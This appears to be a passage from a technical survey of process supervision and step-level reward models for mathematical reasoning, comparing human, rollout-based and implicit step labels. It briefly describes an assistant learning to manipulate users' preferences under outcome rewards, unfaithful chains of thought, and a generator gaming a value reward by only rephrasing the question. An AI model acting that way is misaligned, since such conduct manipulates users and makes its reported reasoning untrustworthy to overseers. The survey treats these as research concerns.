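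The researchers suggest that a verifier can recognise a good step more easily than it can solve the problem itself and compare answers. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely produce right answers.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general explanation for verifiers that write out their thoughts before predicting the outcome. Let R be the solution, D whether its outcome is right, Y the correct step labels and Z the verifier's thoughts. If the verifier's predictions are wrong with probability Pₑ, then

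I(Y; Z | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

Here I is the information the thoughts contain about the step labels, and each H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss before the verifier generates its thoughts (1 bit), the verifier is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

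The guarantee weakens if the verifier can predict the outcome from a superficial feature of the solution, if it predicts outcomes badly, or if steps and outcomes are only weakly related. It also does little to ensure that the verifier can locate errors, because a verifier could supply 0.43 bits just by detecting that a solution contains an error, without identifying the step.

### Step labels on competition problems

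Lightman and colleagues compared verifiers on the harder MATH problems, using far more labels. They judged each verifier by best-of-N. One fixed generator, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote N solutions to each problem, the verifier chose one, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

The 800,000 labels in PRM800K cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The annotators could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, so that they would not favour one approach.

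Many solutions contain obvious errors that a verifier can already detect, so the researchers mostly chose "convincing wrong-answer solutions" for labelling rather than a random sample. These had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labelling them would correct it. The researchers retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. Only 14% of the labelled solutions had the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

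"Let's Verify Step by Step" moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set to have enough training problems, and tested on the remaining 500. The process reward model (PRM) scored a solution by multiplying its step scores, so steps with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4 give 0.38. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

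The PRM could also find rare correct solutions. One problem asks for the simplified value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and only 0.1% of the generator's solutions (about two in 1,860) were correct. The PRM ranked one of them first. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, which suggests that it scored some wrong solutions too highly. The PRM did not get worse on these problems.

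The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour, and answered 1/6, and the PRM accepted this count. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

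*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that switching from outcome to process supervision improved performance about as much as using eight times more training compute would have. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, though this excludes the annotators' work.

### Making the comparison fair

The main experiment does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different data. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's solutions were chosen to be instructive. Some of the ORM's labels were also wrong, because solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labeled correct.

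Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute. The large PRM took the place of the human annotators. They trained three kinds of verifier on the same solutions:

- one learned from the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first error
- one learned only whether the large PRM had accepted every step
- one learned only whether the final answer was right.

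The verifier trained on step labels did best for every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The verifier trained on whether all steps were acceptable did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers, so training data in which faulty steps lead to correct answers does some damage. But step labels still had an advantage when such lucky answers were not a factor, which is good evidence that knowing the location of the error helps.

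The labels in this experiment came from a model, so they were probably more consistent than human labels. The small verifiers were also learning to copy the large one, and step labels reveal more of its judgment than a single label for the whole solution does. The experiment shows that step labels help when they come from a good and consistent labeler, but it can't show how much disagreement among human labelers would reduce the benefit.

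The researchers used the same set-up to test how to choose solutions for labelling. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer solutions it rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. This form of active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. That estimate compares two fitted trend lines, and the largest actively chosen training set fell slightly below its line. Retraining the small PRM along the way made the process unstable and did not improve results, although the researchers had used that approach to build PRM800K.

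Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on questions from recent AP exams, which are for American high-school students taking university-level courses, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. The models could not have seen these questions in pretraining. Each verifier chose among 100 solutions for each question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
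| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including physics and chemistry, which its labels did not cover. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. These results support the claim that step-trained verifiers generalise, but the exams are small. The PRM beat majority voting by two questions in physics, and it beat the ORM by only three or four questions on the AMC problems, which most resemble its training data.

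All these scores depend on final answers. They show that the PRM is better at finding solutions with right answers, but Lightman and colleagues did not have people check how many of the chosen solutions contained mistakes.

### Why the two studies differ

On GSM8K, replacing the ORM with a PRM lowered the final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%. On MATH, the same change raised the share of problems solved by almost six percentage points. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, about 80 times fewer than PRM800K. In the small-scale experiments on MATH, a small amount of process supervision also did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the number of step labels grew.

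The design of the earlier study made a large gap even less likely, because the two verifiers shared most of their training. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they built their PRM from the ORM, which had already learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, and adjusted it gently with the step labels.

The problems probably mattered too. Lucky answers are rarer on GSM8K than on MATH, so an ORM has cleaner labels there, and short solutions leave less doubt about where an error occurred. Lightman and colleagues did not repeat their comparison on GSM8K, so it is hard to separate the effect of the problems from that of the number of labels. Model size seems less important, since their small models also benefited from step labels.

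The earlier study also gives less reason to expect good results on unfamiliar problems. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, and the kind of supervision made no clear difference. The model trained on written solutions had an error of 67.6% with majority voting, 67.7% with the PRM and 65.4% with the ORM. With so few labels, the PRM may not have learned anything that would carry over to these problems.

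### Whether answers could be enough in principle

If step labels help, the reason could be that answers contain too little information or that existing methods use that information poorly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from total rewards requires more data than learning from step rewards by an amount that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

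Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. The obvious worry is that errors could cancel, with one step's reward too high and another's too low. Suppose, though, that solutions can start in two ways, a or b, reach the same intermediate position, and finish in two ways, c or d. The totals for a + c, a + d and b + c determine the total for the missing combination:

b + d = (b + c) + (a + d) − (a + c).

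The learner can evaluate a solution that was not in its training data because the data included the solution's parts in other combinations. It does not need information about how the reward divides between the solution's beginning and end.

For a generator π, let J(π) be its true average reward and Ĵ(π) the average according to the estimated step rewards. With high probability,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

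where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |𝓡| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π is more likely to reach some position and take some step there than the generator that produced the data.

The theorem requires that the data cover the positions and steps the new generator will use, that the true step rewards be among the reward functions under consideration, and that the totals be sums of those rewards. It applies to a fixed dataset, not to a model that collects new data as it learns.

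Coverage is a serious problem for language models. A model's position is normally the whole text so far, so two solutions with different beginnings never reach the same position, and the learner cannot recombine their parts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token counts as a step, covering every position means covering every whole solution. If a new generator is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 tokens, it is about a million times as likely to write all 20. C is then about a million, which makes the guarantee of little use.

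*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that long reasoning falls outside the theorem's conditions because the final answer carries too little information about early steps. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the information about an earlier one, an answer k steps later preserves at most ηᵏ. With η = 0.85, at most 4% is left after 20 steps, so the data needed to judge early steps from answers grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their outcomes are correlated. Labels at regular intervals would be enough, since no step would then be far from a label.

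How well this describes mathematics depends on η. In the pencil problem, a wrong product almost always leads to a wrong answer, so hardly any information is lost. More is lost in a long solution where the model corrects itself, or where it would probably have failed later anyway.

Whether outcome feedback is enough also depends on the problem when models gather data as they learn. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a suitable measure of coverage is small. But they also construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes more samples than learning from step rewards, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward.

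Even where the theorem of Jia and colleagues applies, it addresses only part of the case for process supervision. It concerns how well a model can maximise a total reward, and assumes that people care about this total. If the total depends only on the answer, no amount of data will distinguish solution C from solution A. Adding up true step rewards would not solve this either if a solution is valid only when every step is. In Emadi's example, each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be correct. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all are correct is 37%.

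Jia and colleagues also studied how to turn outcomes into step rewards. They prove that rewarding each step by its "advantage", the change it makes to the expected total reward, leads to the same best generator as the true rewards. Using the expected reward after the step, without subtracting the expected reward before it, can lead to a much worse generator, because later rewards are then counted several times. This matters for automatic labels, which often estimate the chance of success after each step.

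### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Some researchers favour process supervision for safety as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, describes it as directly training a model to write a chain of thought that people endorse. With outcome supervision, people approve only the result, and a model may reach it in ways they would reject or not understand.

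Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and might therefore learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action as it happens, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for that action, so the assistant has no incentive to cause the change. This works only if people understand the actions well enough to judge them. For tasks such as designing a computer chip, it may be much easier to measure the result than to evaluate every decision.

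Safer methods often make models less capable, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since their PRM also found more right answers. But they never used a verifier to train the generator, so their results do not show that process supervision makes a model reason in ways people endorse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, similarly objected that the experiments measured capability and that the link to safety was only an analogy.

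The argument also assumes that the chain of thought is faithful. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that nobody can confirm this from the text alone. If the chain of thought is not faithful, rewarding good steps may teach a model to write better explanations without changing how it reaches its answers.

Uesato and colleagues expect the choice between feedback on answers and feedback on steps to matter more outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. But a model trained on user satisfaction scores may be rewarded for manipulating the user.

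## Automatic step labels and what they measure

If a problem has a known answer, researchers can label the steps of a solution without annotators. To label a step, they have a model finish the solution from that step several times and count how many attempts reach the known answer. Each completion is called a rollout, and a label computed from the count is called a Monte Carlo label. Researchers can produce millions of these labels, but the count does not directly measure whether a step is correct.

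### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. They labelled each step of a solution as follows:

1. Take the problem and the solution up to and including the step.
2. Have a model, called the completer, sample N rollouts from that point.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the known answer.
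4. Turn the number of successes, K, into a label.

There are two ways to do the last part:

soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The PRM then trains on these labels with the same loss as on human labels, although soft labels can be fractions. The loss for a soft label of 0.375 is lowest when the PRM's score is also 0.375, so a PRM trained on soft labels learns to predict the completer's success rate.

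Wang, Li and colleagues used Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, as the completer and sampled eight rollouts per step. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained their PRMs on the hard labels. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 256 solutions.

| Generator | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH-500: majority vote | MATH-500: ORM | MATH-500: PRM |
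|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| Llemma-34B | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM beat the ORM by more on MATH than on GSM8K, as in the studies with human labels. When the PRM supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM reward, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

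On MATH, the automatic labels produced a better verifier than the human labels in PRM800K, though not necessarily because the labels themselves were better. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger, and that PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those their verifier had to judge.

Math-Shepherd checked its automatic labels against 160 GSM8K steps annotated by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the hand annotations 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, and it was much lower when the completer had not seen the questions in training.

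### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 rollouts. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates that collecting the data and training a PRM this way takes about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM.

Searching for the first error takes fewer rollouts than testing every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm called OmegaPRM that does this. Suppose a solution has 16 steps and a wrong answer. OmegaPRM samples eight rollouts from the end of step 8. If at least one reaches the right answer, it takes the first eight steps to be correct and tries step 12 next. If none does, it tries step 4. Each test halves the range, so the search takes four tests and 32 rollouts,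 compared with 128 rollouts for testing every step. In general, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, where k is the number of rollouts per test and M is the number of steps.

The search relies on every test giving the right result. If a completer recovers from an error in step 3, the search moves to the second half of the solution and can no longer find that error.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches them for errors. It favours rollouts that reached a wrong answer from a point where most others succeeded, since these probably contain an avoidable mistake. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by testing every step. Halving the range alone would save far less than that, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

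Gemini Pro's score on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4% with voting and the resulting PRM, and most of the gain came from voting. A majority vote among 64 solutions scored 67.2%, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the other 2.2 points. Weighting them by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K instead gave 67.6%.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, save rollouts by adapting to the difficulty of the problem. They found that first errors come earlier in solutions to harder problems, so they start the search nearer the beginning of those solutions. They also sample more rollouts when successes are rare. Labeling this way takes 64% less computation than checking the steps in order.

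Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six rollouts per step and add more, up to 32, where the estimate is still uncertain. With their PRM, GLM-4-9B scored 76.2% on MATH-500. They write that some of the PRM's training problems came from MATH-500, so this score is poor evidence of how well the PRM would work on new problems.

### Correctness and value

Suppose a model has written "4 × 6 = 26" in the pencil problem, and the completer samples eight rollouts from there. Three correct the error and reach 15, while the other five continue to 26 − 9 = 17. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is "correct", although the step is false. Now suppose the first step of a solution to a very hard problem is sound, but the completer almost never solves such problems. If all eight rollouts fail, the soft label is 0 and the hard label is "incorrect".

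| Partial solution | Is the step correct? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | correct |
| 4 × 6 = 26 | no | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | correct |
| Sound step on a very hard problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

Rollouts estimate what researchers call the value of a partial solution:

V(x, s₁…sₜ) = P(the final answer is right | problem x, steps s₁…sₜ, completer π).

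A step's correctness depends only on the steps written so far, while its value also depends on the completer, because value measures what will probably happen next. The incorrect step "4 × 6 = 26" would have a value close to 1 if the completer always rechecked its work, and close to 0 if it never did.

The term "process reward model" covers models trained to predict either quantity, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model, DuaShepherd, that predicts both with separate outputs and did better than a model that predicted only value.

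The number of rollouts affects the two kinds of label differently. If a partial solution has value v, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ.

The false step "4 × 6 = 26", with v = 0.375 and N = 8, has a 98% chance of passing, meaning that at least one rollout reaches the correct answer. A false step with a value of only 0.05 passes 34% of the time with 8 rollouts and 96% of the time with 64. This explains why extra rollouts made the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* less accurate. On hard problems, extra rollouts can help because they give a sound step more chances to reach the correct answer.

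Soft labels get closer to v as N grows, but with eight rollouts the standard error, √(v(1 − v)/N), is still 0.17 in this example. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the count itself, "3 of 8", instead of treating 0.375 as the exact value. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive hard labels are least reliable for steps with few successful rollouts.

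Sun and colleagues reduce both kinds of error by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the question alone. They call this ratio the step's contribution and label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. If the completer nearly always solves the pencil problem, "4 × 6 = 26" has a ratio of about 0.375 and is labelled incorrect. If a sound step leaves the success rate on a hard problem at 1%, the ratio is 1 and the step is labelled correct. However, the method samples from the question alone until it has more than ten successes, which can take a thousand rollouts when the success rate is 1%. A PRM trained on only 50,000 steps labelled this way did slightly better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among solutions by Gemma2-2B and Phi-3-mini.

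Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often Monte Carlo labels are wrong on harder problems. They compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement on 61% to 67% of the steps. Larger completers did not improve agreement. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 63.1%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 65.5%. A stronger completer solves more problems from correct steps, but it also reaches the correct answer more often from incorrect steps.

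### Rollouts, a model's judgment and human labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of step labels by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on each. Two of the datasets were labeled using rollouts, one was labeled by a larger model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that read the steps, and one was PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's ProcessBench F1 score, which combines its accuracy at finding first errors with its accuracy at accepting correct solutions.

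| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

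The PRM trained on human labels had the best average score, although its dataset was the smallest. The labels covered only MATH problems, but this PRM also did best on the two olympiad sets. Some of its advantage may come from the solutions in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues chose to be instructive, and from the similarity between PRM800K's problems and those in ProcessBench.

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner, because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. Rollouts gave better results on GSM8K and much worse ones on olympiad problems. The PRM trained on them accepted only 41% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if rollouts often label sound steps on hard problems as wrong. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem, accepting 94% of the correct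 solutions and finding only 7% of the errors. When the four PRMs instead chose among eight solutions by the same generator, their average accuracies were within two points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place its first error at the same step. If the rollouts label "4 × 6 = 26" correct and the judge labels it wrong, the filter discards the solution. It also discards a solution if the judge labels a step correct but no rollout from that step succeeded. The filter removes solutions without correcting labels, so the mistakes that remain are those both methods made.

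About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on those that passed did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

Filtering also affected the choice between hard and soft labels. The two gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues argue that correctness is a yes-or-no matter, so a soft label of 0.6 on a sound step only confuses the PRM. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy on a small set of labelled steps compared with 63.3% for hard labels, but they had not filtered their data with a judge.

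Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one successful rollout before labeling a step "correct". Each increase in the threshold tended to make the PRM worse, presumably because it rejected more sound steps along with false ones.

On ProcessBench, the final PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 with 7 billion weights and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller one did better than both the PRM trained on PRM800K, which scored 56.5, and the judge that had helped label its training data, which scored 61.2 when it judged the solutions directly. Automatic labels can therefore produce a better verifier than human labels, at least with several times as many solutions and a second source to check the automatic labels against.

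Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead of discarding them. A model checks whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step being labeled. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure. In the pencil example, all three successes after "4 × 6 = 26" would become failures, and the hard label would change to "incorrect". With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, relabeling raised agreement with human labels from 61% to as much as 71%, and raised the trained PRM's average score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

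This doesn't help with sound steps that no rollout could complete. For those, Xie and colleagues retrain the PRM several times, each time replacing any label that differs greatly from the PRM's prediction. This raised the score to 57.4. The method depends on the PRM being right more often than the labels it replaces, so it could reinforce the PRM's mistakes if the initial labels were bad enough.

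### Progress as the target

Zhang and colleagues treat value as a poor substitute for correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that correctness is the wrong target when the aim is to find right answers. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds an approach that works, and rewarding only correctness may discourage this exploration. They propose rewarding progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success.

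Value alone does not measure progress, because it also depends on how promising the solution was before the step. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%. Another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. A search that keeps the partial solution with the highest value keeps the first, although its latest step did harm. The progress of a step, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage, is

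A(step t) = V(x, s₁…sₜ) − V(x, s₁…sₜ₋₁).

Here the advantages are −0.05 and +0.20. In the pencil problem, if all rollouts succeed from the question alone, "4 × 6 = 26" has an advantage of 0.375 − 1 = −0.625. If the model then writes "Wait, 4 × 6 = 24", that step gets +0.625. "24 is an even number" gets 0. The sound step on the very hard problem also gets 0 if the completer fails both before and after it, which is at least better than labelling the step incorrect.

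Setlur and colleagues call the model that supplies the rollouts the prover, and they argue that it should not be the generator. Reinforcement learning on final answers already uses the generator's own advantages, so adding them again as step rewards provides no information. The prover should also be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover reaches the correct answer from almost any partial solution and a very weak one almost never does, so both give nearly every step an advantage close to 0.

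One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the generator make K attempts and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the generator's chance of success is p, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose the generator has a 10% chance of success after one step and a 30% chance after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 34% and 76%, which separates the steps more clearly. With K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, so the difference nearly disappears. K = 4 worked best in Setlur and colleagues' experiments with Gemma models.

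They trained verifiers, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's advantages. The reward for a step combines the generator's value with the prover's advantage:

reward = V_generator + α × A_prover,

where α sets the weight of progress. They used this reward in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best at each step. On MATH, it was more than 8% more accurate than having an ORM choose among complete solutions. That comparison changes both the search method and the reward, but beam search guided by value alone also needed about eight times as much computation to do as well.

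In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the samples. A weak prover was sometimes best, and the 2-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 9-billion-parameter one even for training the larger model. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded steps by their value under a strong prover, the generator learned to only rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

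These results fit the theorem by Jia and colleagues that rewarding advantages does not change which generator is best, while rewarding values may. But the results measure whether answers are right, and a verifier that predicts progress would be an unreliable test of whether a proof is valid. A false step can have an advantage of 0 if the prover always recovers from it, and a true step can have a negative advantage if it leads to a dead end.

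A PRM trained for correctness may be a poor guide for search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) used the PRM associated with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to guide a search through partial solutions. The search did not significantly improve on choosing among complete solutions, and the PRM's scores were poor estimates of value, especially late in a solution. The experiment covered only 23 problems, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

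### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues showed that a model can provide step rewards without step labels or rollouts. Their method uses two language models, a fixed reference model π_ref and a copy π_θ that they train. The reward for a complete solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a positive constant. The reward is positive if the trained model gives the solution a higher probability than the reference model does. Training needs only outcome labels. In one version, the model's estimate that the answer is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−r(y))), and training minimises the same loss as for an ORM.

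A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum. The reward accumulated by the end of step t is

qₜ = β log [π_θ(s₁…sₜ) / π_ref(s₁…sₜ)],

and the reward for step t alone is

qₜ − qₜ₋₁ = β log [π_θ(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁)].

If the reference model gives "4 × 6 = 26" a probability of 2% and the trained model gives it 0.5%, then with β = 0.05 the step's reward is 0.05 × log 0.25, or about −0.07.

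The accumulated reward qₜ is also a kind of value. Let c be a continuation of the partial solution, so that y consists of s₁…sₜ followed by c. By the definition of the reward,

e^(r(y)/β) = [π_θ(s₁…sₜ) × π_θ(c | s₁…sₜ)] / [π_ref(s₁…sₜ) × π_ref(c | s₁…sₜ)].

To average this over the continuations the reference model would write, multiply by π_ref(c | s₁…sₜ) and add up over all c. The two factors π_ref(c | s₁…sₜ) cancel, and the probabilities π_θ(c | s₁…sₜ) add up to 1. This leaves π_θ(s₁…sₜ) / π_ref(s₁…sₜ), and therefore

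qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over the reference model's continuations. The two models' probabilities thus give the result of averaging over all possible rollouts without sampling any.

This average gives extra weight to high rewards. It approaches the ordinary mean, like a soft label, as β grows, and the maximum, like a hard label, as β approaches 0. If three in eight continuations had a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the mean would be 0.375 and the maximum 1. Apart from a constant that shifts all the rewards equally, qₜ would be 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments.

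The equation holds for any two language models that can produce the same texts, even if neither has learned any mathematics. It guarantees that qₜ is consistent with the learned reward r, but whether r reflects if an answer is correct depends on training.

Yuan and colleagues trained verifiers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested them by having them choose among solutions to MATH-500 problems. Their best verifier, which learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4% across three generators, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd's method on the same data. Further training on Monte Carlo step labels did not help, though they caution that noise in those labels may be the reason.

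Such models have been much worse at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs trained with this approach, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, which scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Both rejected more than half of the correct GSM8K solutions.

### Linking the steps to the outcome

Most PRMs are trained to score each partial solution separately, with nothing in the training objective to connect one score to the next or to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect them through a method called conditional reward modelling. For each step, the model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it was still on course before. The probability that it is still on course after step t is then

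S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores, but only after training. Here the product is part of the training. For a solution with the right answer, the loss is −log S(T), where T is the last step. For a solution with a wrong answer that first goes wrong at step z, the loss is

−log(1 − S(T)) − log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1))].

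The first term trains the model to predict that the solution fails, and the second trains it to predict the step where it fails. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards for all steps sum to log S(T).

This model, trained on Math-Shepherd data, chose a correct answer from 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 56.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data and 49.2% for an ORM. But the method assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no wrong steps. For solution C, the loss would push h towards 0 for every step, including the incorrect "4 × 6 = 26".

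Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow a solution to recover. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step: a break probability aₜ, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability bₜ, that it resolves an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t, then

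gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)bₜ, with g₀ = 1.

Suppose the model gives "4 × 6 = 26" a break probability of 0.95, so the score after that step is g₁ = 0.05. If the next step, "Wait, 4 × 6 = 24", has a break probability of 0.01 and a repair probability of 0.9, then g₂ = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.90. Without repair, g₂ would stay at about 0.05. The score therefore measures whether the reasoning is valid at the current step, which is close to the rule Yang and colleagues proposed for long, self-correcting solutions.

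Step labels train gₜ wherever they exist, and outcome labels train its final value. Because that value depends on every earlier break and repair probability, outcome labels also help the model learn to judge intermediate steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions with outcome labels, which a model had filtered to remove doubtful cases.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | ProcessBench | Beam search |
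|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7% |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 69.5% |
| Both, without repair | 64.5 | 68.9% |
| Both, with repair | 65.8 | 72.2% |

The beam search column gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and a set of Chinese college-entrance problems. Outcome labels were much more useful than step labels for guiding the search but slightly less useful for finding errors. We would expect this if search depends more on value and error detection depends more on correctness. Repair made only a small difference on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error, not whether it can detect that a later step has fixed it.

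## Verifiers that reason in words and the checking of proofs

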